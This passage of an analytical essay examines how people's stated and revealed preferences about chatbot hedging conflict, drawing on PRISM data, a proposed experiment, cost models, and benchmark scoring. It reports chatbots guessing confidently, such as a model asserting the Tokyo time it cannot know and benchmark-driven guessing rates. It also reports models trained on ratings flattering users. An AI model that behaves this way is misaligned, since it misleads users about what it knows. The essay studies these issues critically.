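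Both examples come from 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so they can't show how common such differences are. A broader set of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges gives a better idea. The same person's scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of those pairs (20%). Some of these differences may be reasonable, because PRISM showed several answers side by side and a person might give a greeting a lower score when a better one appeared next to it.

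Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various prompts were. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's classification of 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, so the inconsistency didn't average out. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything 100 will look consistent. The 18.6% figure is about judgments of harm and shouldn't be applied to choices between hedged and confident answers.

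Direct choices between two answers are unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a person, ten people repeated some of their choices after three days. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, where random choice would give 50%. When they had first called their preferred answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 comparisons, which is too close to half to rule out guessing. Someone who chose independently each time and picked their usual favourite 80% of the time would be expected to repeat 68% of their choices (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

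Random choices alone can't explain Arena's 41%. Like random labelling errors, they pull the figure towards 50%, which makes any true preference for confidence look weaker than it is.

Opinions formed on the spot are a bigger problem. A visitor who can't judge two answers but has to vote may pick the one that sounds surer because that is the most obvious difference between them. Enough visitors like this would produce a steady lead for confident answers, though few of them would defend that preference if asked. The 41% is good evidence of how people vote on that website. To establish a lasting preference for confidence, researchers would need to show that the same people keep choosing confident answers on different days, and after they learn which answers were wrong.

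### The same people two years later

In September 2025, 530 PRISM participants returned for PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues showed them their own 2023 descriptions of ideal AI behaviour, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. When invited to edit the text, 46.8% did, mostly making small changes. People's stated wishes therefore seem much steadier than their scores. But it is easy to agree with one's own words, and those who made edits started from the old text, so asking the question again without showing the earlier answers might have revealed more change.

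The researchers sorted the wishes into 20 clusters, including "consistency and uncertainty disclosure". This cluster didn't grow significantly over the two years, although the participants were using AI far more. It mixes the wish for admitted uncertainty with a wish for reliable answers, just as the codes that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale applied to the 2023 replies mix admitted uncertainty with something else.

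PRISM-X also shows that measured preferences depend on how people express them. Participants talked to four models side by side, then scored and ranked them. The model with the highest score was also ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants gave the scores and rankings in the same session, so changes of mind over the years can't explain the mismatches.

GPT-5.4 also rated how far each model in the study committed to clear positions instead of hedging. Holding length and three other traits constant, more committed models didn't get detectably higher scores (*p* = 0.711), but participants were slightly more likely to rank them first (an odds ratio of 1.07, *p* = 0.004). The same people, judging the same conversations, therefore showed a small preference against hedging in their rankings but no detectable one in their scores. The measure covers hedging about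 opinions as well as facts, so it provides little evidence about Maria's kind of question.

Two of the four models had been trained on the PRISM scores from 2023. They committed to clear positions slightly less than the other two, by 0.11 points on a ten-point scale, and flattered users more. This suggests that training on these people's scores doesn't always push a model towards firmer opinions.

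### A direct test

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would ask people for both broad and specific preferences, then have them judge answers that vary in controlled ways. For admitted uncertainty, it could work like this:

1. Participants rate how important it is that a chatbot admits uncertainty about medicines. They also say whether they want it to write "I'm not sure" when it has doubts, even if some of those warnings prove unnecessary.
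2. A week later, they see two chatbots, Blue and Green, answer the same 40 questions. Both always make the same claim, which is wrong half the time. Blue states every claim plainly, and Green adds a hedge to 16 of them. For each of those 16, participants pick the answer they would rather have received.
3. They learn which claims were right. For a random half of the participants, Green hedged 12 wrong claims and 4 right ones, so its hedges were informative. For the other half, it hedged 8 of each, so its hedges were useless.
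4. They choose again, with 40 new questions and the same pattern of hedges.
5. They pick one chatbot for a paid round of 40 questions. Each correct final answer earns 10 cents, and looking up the correct answer costs 5 cents.

Both chatbots make the same claim, so accuracy can't explain why someone prefers the plain answer. The answers should also be the same length. In PRISM-X, the odds that a participant would choose an answer were 1.57 times as high for each extra 100 characters, so a 28-character hedge could raise the odds by about 13% through length alone. The researchers should randomize the answers' positions and repeat six of the pairs before step 3 to see how stable the choices are. Because half the claims are false, the researchers must also give all participants the correct information before they leave.

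The test includes both informative and useless hedges because people react to where hedges appear. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, the study of puzzle moves, hedges based on the model's own uncertainty sometimes appeared on right moves. People accepted 49% of those moves, compared with 87% when the same moves had no hedge. Their acceptance of wrong moves that the model failed to hedge rose from 56% to 62%. A test with only one pattern of hedges can't show whether people dislike hedges in general or just badly placed ones.

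The paid round tests whether people value a system that admits uncertainty, which is closer to what they say they want than a choice between two sentences is. When the hedges are informative, 16 of Green's 24 plain answers are right. Someone who accepts those 24 and looks up the 16 hedged ones earns 16 × 10 cents for the right answers and 16 × 5 cents for the lookups, a total of 240 cents. With Blue, accepting everything or looking everything up earns 200 cents. When the hedges are useless, people can also expect 200 cents with Green.

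For each person, the researchers would calculate *H*₁ and *H*₂, the shares of the 16 pairs in which they picked the hedged answer before and after learning which claims were right. They would then compute:

- the link between words and choices, which is the average *H*₁ of people who said they wanted hedges minus the average *H*₁ of everyone else
- repeatability, which is the share of repeated pairs in which people made the same choice
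- the effect of learning, which is the average rise from *H*₁ to *H*₂ with informative hedges minus the rise with useless ones
- the share of people who picked Green for the paid round.

Suppose the hedged answer's share rises from 40% to 58% when the hedges are informative and from 40% to 46% when they are useless. The effect of learning is then 18 − 6 = 12 points. The other 6 points probably come from general wariness after seeing so many wrong claims.

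| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| People who said they wanted hedges pick them more often than others do | Statements predict choices, even if both groups mostly pick plain answers |
| There is no link, but people repeat their choices | People have steady tastes that the survey questions missed |
| There is no link, and people repeat their choices only about half the time | The choices are too unstable to test the statements |
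| *H* rises more with informative hedges | People had avoided hedges partly because they didn't know the hedges marked errors |
| With informative hedges, *H* stays low but most people pick Green | People like reading plain answers but value a system that warns them |
| With informative hedges, *H* stays low and most people pick Blue | People have a real taste for confidence and will give up money for it |

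The last result would be the strongest evidence against taking people's stated wish at face value, provided they had noticed that the hedges were informative. The researchers could check this by asking them to estimate how many of Green's hedged answers were right. Someone who says half didn't learn the pattern. A questionnaire on the need for cognitive closure (the desire for a firm answer) could help explain why people differ. *Why Bother Me Again?* predicts that people with a strong need for closure will prefer a chatbot to hide its uncertainty.

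Each person has to make enough choices for researchers to measure their preferences reliably. Chen and colleagues found real differences in how people weighted features such as length, but about six conversations per person were too few to estimate each individual's preferences reliably. Estimates from two halves of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02 on average. Suppose that in the proposed test, people's true rates of picking hedged answers average 40%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and correlate at 0.3 with a perfectly measured wish for hedges. With six choices per person, the observed correlation would be about 0.19, and researchers would need roughly 225 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 16 choices, the correlation would be about 0.24, and they would need roughly 135 people.

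## Deciding how much each measure should count

Until someone runs a test like that, developers have to use conflicting measures to decide how their chatbots express doubt. They could follow what people say they want, what people choose, what people endorse once they know which answers were right, or what leads to the best decisions. In Maria's case, only following what people choose favours the confident wrong answer about grapefruit juice. The other three policies favour the hedged answer, but they can conflict in other cases. For example, someone might sincerely want every doubt flagged, then make worse decisions because they see so many warnings that they stop reading them.

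### What people say and what they choose

A developer sets a rule for millions of answers, and researchers can ask people about such a rule directly in a survey, whereas a click only records a choice between two answers. Survey respondents can also think about why they want warnings without a confident tone swaying them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman take this approach furthest with their values cards, which would guide a model by what people say matters in a particular situation. Wineburg and Ziv (2025), who work on history teaching, add a reason that doesn't depend on any single answer. In *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, they worry that a chatbot that avoids saying "I don't know" sets a poor example for students learning to weigh evidence.

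People can agree with a survey item without weighing the annoyance of needless warnings. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 79% considered it important to know *when* a chatbot was unsure about health. Hedging every health answer wouldn't tell them that. A better question can partly solve this problem, for instance by stating how many correct answers will carry a needless warning, but imagining those warnings still isn't the same as reading them. Stated wishes are therefore good evidence about whether people want chatbots to admit uncertainty, but weaker evidence about how often chatbots should hedge, or in what words.

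People who choose between answers see the actual answers, including any clutter. They know better than a developer how much they are willing to read, and overriding them can be condescending. Developers who train chatbots on human choices at least partly act on this view. User feedback also shapes later changes in tone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 describe an update to ChatGPT that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to feedback. Users apparently disliked both needless hedges and excessive emphasis, which fits the experiments in which plain wording did best.

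DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, objects that people reward answers that seem helpful, so chatbots learn to sound knowledgeable whether or not they are. In one of his examples, a model states the exact time in Tokyo, then admits when challenged that it has no access to real-time data. A user who didn't challenge it would have no reason to give the first answer a lower rating, just as Maria had no reason to reject the claim about the juice.

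People reward correct answers when they can recognise them, and the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were much better than an older one at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. DeVilling therefore goes too far when he writes that truth "carries no gradient" in this kind of training, meaning that nothing pushes the model towards it. People's choices deserve the most weight on things they can see for themselves, such as length and tone, and on subjects they know well, but little weight when they can't see the error.

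### What people endorse once they know the truth

Someone who favors relying on people's choices could answer DeVilling by giving people the missing information and letting them choose again. The economist John Harsanyi defended a general version of this idea. He held that a person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. With chatbots, this approach leaves the decision to users but stops hidden errors from distorting it.

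Hindsight also distorts people's judgments, though. Once people know that an answer was right, they see the hedge as needless, and once they know it was wrong, they wish they had been warned. Only a chatbot that hedged all of its errors and nothing else would satisfy these judgments, and no developer can build one. After Warren and colleagues' participants learned the truth, correctness affected their trust so strongly that the type of signal made no detectable difference.

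It would be fairer to ask people about a policy than about single answers. Researchers could show them a chatbot's record on 100 questions, then ask whether they want the same chatbot for their next 100. The chatbot might have attached warnings to 20 answers, of which 12 were wrong and 8 were right, and made 8 other errors without a warning. People would then know how reliable the warnings were, and they couldn't ask for a chatbot that flags every error and no right answers. Few ordinary users will sit through such a demonstration, so a small, well-informed group would have to stand in for everyone else.

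### What leads to good decisions

A developer could instead choose whichever wording leads to the best decisions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, that was first-person hedging, which made people more accurate but less keen to use the system. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, leans towards this policy. Under these rules, models should mention a doubt when it would or should change what the user does, and take more care when a wrong answer could do more harm.

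People care about more than accuracy, however, and whoever decides how much weight each kind of mistake gets largely determines which policy scores best. A developer afraid of lawsuits might treat every accepted error as a disaster and hedge everything. One reply is that users can set the weights themselves, for example through choice experiments.

An invented example shows how much those weights matter. A chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. People accept every unhedged answer. When an answer is hedged, half of them check it elsewhere, a quarter accept it anyway and a quarter reject it. Checking always shows whether the answer is right, and rejecting a wrong answer carries no penalty.

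For a recipe question, such as how long to boil an egg, accepting a wrong answer costs 30 cents in spoiled food, rejecting a right one costs 20 cents, and checking takes 50 cents' worth of time. For a drug dose, on average, accepting a wrong answer costs $500, rejecting a right one costs $100, and checking costs $5.

| Policy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Checks | Cost for recipes | Cost for drug doses |
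|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 20 | 0 | 0 | $6.00 | $10,000 |
| Hedges on 12 wrong and 8 right answers | 11 | 2 | 10 | $8.70 | $5,750 |
| Hedges on 4 wrong and 16 right answers | 17 | 4 | 10 | $10.90 | $8,950 |
| Hedges on all answers, people react as before | 5 | 20 | 50 | $30.50 | $4,750 |
| Hedges on all answers, 90% accept and 10% check | 18 | 0 | 10 | $10.40 | $9,050 |

For recipes, plain answers are cheapest because a check costs more than the mistake it might prevent. For drug doses, informative hedges save $4,250. If the chatbot places the same number of hedges regardless of which answers are wrong, the saving falls to $1,050. These hedges still save money because they prompt some people to check.

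Hedging every drug answer is the cheapest policy if people keep reacting to the hedges. But someone who sees the same warning on every answer will probably start to ignore it. If nine in ten people accept the hedged answers and the rest check, the cost rises to $9,050, and hedging only the doubtful answers would be much better.

The same costs also show when a single answer should carry a hedge. Suppose it has a probability *p* of being right, and *W*, *R* and *C* are the costs of accepting a wrong answer, rejecting a right one and checking. If people react to the hedge as in the first four rows, it pays when:

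0.75(1 − *p*)*W* > 0.25*pR* + 0.5*C*

The left side is the harm that the hedge prevents, and the right side is the harm from needless rejections and the effort of checking. For the drug dose, hedging does more good than harm whenever *p* is below about 93%. For the recipe, it never does, however doubtful the answer. DeVilling suggests stating an answer plainly when the model's confidence is above 90% and admitting doubt prominently when it is below 60%. By this comparison, those limits are slightly too low for the drug dose and far too high for the recipe.

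The harm a wrong answer can do depends on more than the question's topic. For example, whether a sauce contains peanuts is a question about a recipe, but a wrong answer could kill someone with an allergy.

This kind of calculation uses each measure for a different purpose, which makes more sense than averaging a survey result of 79% with a win rate of 41%. Experiments on reliance can show how often people accept, reject and check answers. Surveys that ask people to trade one quality for another can help set how much each drawback counts. When two wordings lead to equally good decisions, people's choices can show which one they would rather read. The calculation leaves out people who want to hear about uncertainty as a matter of honesty, even when it wouldn't affect what they do. Their stated wish should count by itself, and a developer could offer a setting that shows more of the chatbot's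 uncertainty.

### Whether users would leave

The commercial argument against admitting uncertainty is that people would leave a chatbot that often answers "I don't know" for one that always gives an answer. If so, the first chatbot's admissions of uncertainty wouldn't help them, because they would be getting confident answers elsewhere.

Some evidence supports this. DeVilling cites earlier research in which rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" made it more truthful but also made it seem less helpful. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system. But impersonal hedges didn't have that effect, so the wording may matter more than the admission. Errors also seem to put people off far more than hedges do. Warren and colleagues' participants were much less willing to use the chatbot after a wrong answer, and the Claude users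 Anthropic interviewed worried about unreliability more than twice as often as about excessive restriction.

These studies recorded people's intentions and complaints, but not whether they stopped using the system. To test the argument, a company could randomly assign users to versions that decline doubtful questions more or less often, then count how many are still using each version six months later.

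Even that test would show what is good for business, which may differ from what is good for users. Suppose that 1% of users leave each time the chatbot says "I don't know", and 5% leave each time they discover an error. The chatbot has an answer with a 40% chance of being right. If users discover every error, guessing loses 0.6 × 5% = 3% of them, so the company keeps more users if the chatbot declines to answer. If they discover only one error in five, guessing loses 0.6%, and the company keeps more users if the chatbot guesses. Guessing and declining lose the same number of users when one error in three is discovered. Maria never finds out that she was wrong about the juice, so the company doesn't lose her as a user by misleading her.

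### Tests that reward guessing

Chatbots might guess confidently even if users didn't like confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025) argues that standard training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most tests report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. Guessing 10 September has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while admitting ignorance always scores zero. Over 3,650 such questions, guessing would score about ten points and produce about 3,640 false birthdays.

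OpenAI also compares two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini does slightly better than gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 24 right answers per 100 questions compared with 22, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers (75 compared with 26). Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes awarding 1 point for a right answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If each error loses 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

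If the penalty is *k*, a guess with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, so guessing raises the average score only when *p* is above *k* / (1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Choosing a penalty therefore requires judging how harmful errors are, and a test for medical chatbots should have a larger penalty than one for trivia. OpenAI argues that adding a few such tests won't be enough while the main scoreboards still report only accuracy, because developers will keep building models to do well on those scoreboards.

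DeVilling blames human ratings for the same behaviour, and both explanations could be right. If test scores are an important cause, the confident tone of today's chatbots is poor evidence that users wanted it. Changing the tests wouldn't fix reward models that penalise hedged answers, so developers need to address both.

### OpenAI's rules and how often models guess

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks five outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking is close to Fein and colleagues' ideal ordering for reward models, with "no answer" added in the middle.

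When a model should hedge depends on how the outcomes are scored, not just how they are ranked. Suppose a right plain answer scores 4, a right hedged answer 3, no answer 2, a wrong hedged answer 1 and a wrong plain answer 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, a plain answer earns 4*p* on average, a hedged one earns 1 + 2*p*, and no answer earns 2. The plain answer does best when *p* is above 50%, and no answer does best when *p* is below 50%, so the model should never hedge. Changing the scores to 10, 8, 3, 0 and −10 keeps the same ranking, but hedging then does best when *p* is between about 38% and 83%.

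OpenAI wants its models to reduce uncertainty where they can, not just admit it. For instance, a model should look up the population of Paraguay instead of stating an old census figure. If a photograph of a pill bottle is blurred, it should ask for the name of the medicine instead of saying it looks like ibuprofen. It should express any remaining doubt in ordinary phrases such as "I think", and give percentages only if the user or developer asks for them.

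For medical, legal and financial questions, the rules also call for a short disclaimer that the assistant isn't a professional or that the user should seek qualified help. A disclaimer on every medical answer resembles the policies in the cost example that hedge every answer, because Maria can't tell from it which answers are doubtful.

OpenAI describes its document as an outline of "intended model behavior", and actual behaviour can fall short. The section on uncertainty is a "guideline", the lowest of the document's five levels of authority, so a company that builds a product on the model can tell it to behave differently. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

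Models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, o4-mini didn't correctly answer 76 of every 100 questions, and it gave a wrong answer to 75 of those 76, a guessing rate of 99%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini didn't correctly answer 78, but it gave a wrong answer to only 26 of them, a rate of 33%. The *Model Spec* ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, so the newer model follows it much more closely, though that doesn't show that users prefer that model.

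A guessing rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it doesn't show on its own which model is more useful. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 12 of the rest, while another answers 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on 2 of the rest. The first has a much higher guessing rate, but it gives 30 more right answers. Under Vempala's scoring, the first is better if the penalty for an error is below 3 points, and the second is better if it is above 3, so a person might sensibly use the first for recipes and the second for questions about medicines.

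### Asking annotators to ignore correctness

Developers can also change what they ask people to judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to train a model to express its internal doubt. The model gives a confidence score for each sentence. The main reward depends on how well these scores match the model's internal confidence, which the researchers estimate from how consistently it answers the same question. Well-matched answers count for more if the model also accurately predicts how close the match is. A second model then turns the scores into hedges, using phrases whose perceived confidence people had rated in earlier studies.

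A small Llama model's score rose from 0.60 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 means expressed confidence perfectly matches internal confidence. The method doesn't need people to choose between hedged and plain answers, so their reactions to a confident tone can't directly penalise hedging. But it relies mainly on the model's own consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time can still sound sure.

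To test the finished method, three graduate students who worked with language models compared its hedges with those of an earlier method on 120 examples. They were told to ignore the answers' correctness and length. The new method won 95% to 98% of the comparisons on each of four criteria: variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability for the context. The students agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.93.

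Instructions like these help in comparing wordings, because correctness and length are two of the main things that make ordinary choices hard to interpret. But the instructions also make the task less like real use, because Maria picked the answer she believed, and an annotator who sets belief aside is answering a different question. The students also saw three answers from each system at once. When asked who produced the film *Compliance*, the new method gave a different answer each time, with phrases such as "I could easily be wrong". Anyone who saw all three could tell that the doubt was justified, but a user would normally see only one.

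The instructions also defined a helpful answer as one that helps users judge how far to rely on it. The students were applying the researchers' standard as well as their own tastes, which may be one reason they agreed so closely. Another is that the earlier method often hedged clumsily, as in "It is quite likely that the producer of 'Compliance' is unknown to me." A win rate of 95% or more shows that people prefer good hedges to bad ones, but because both methods were designed to express doubt, it doesn't show whether people prefer hedged answers to plain ones.

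The students' ratings weren't used in the training, but a developer could collect training data with similar instructions. DeVilling suggests something close to this, teaching raters to penalise unjustified assertions. Such instructions might counteract the bias against hedges, but the data would partly reflect the developer's rule, so the developer shouldn't present it as evidence of what users spontaneously prefer.

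A researcher can measure the instruction's effect by giving it to a random half of the annotators. If annotators pick the hedged answer 55% of the time with the instruction and 41% without it, the effect is 14 percentage points. Some of that could be because annotators stopped guessing which answer was correct, and some because the instruction hinted that the researcher wanted them to favour hedges. Repeating the comparison with pairs of answers that make the same claim would help separate the two causes. The hedged and plain answers would then be equally correct, so any remaining effect would be more likely to come from the hint.
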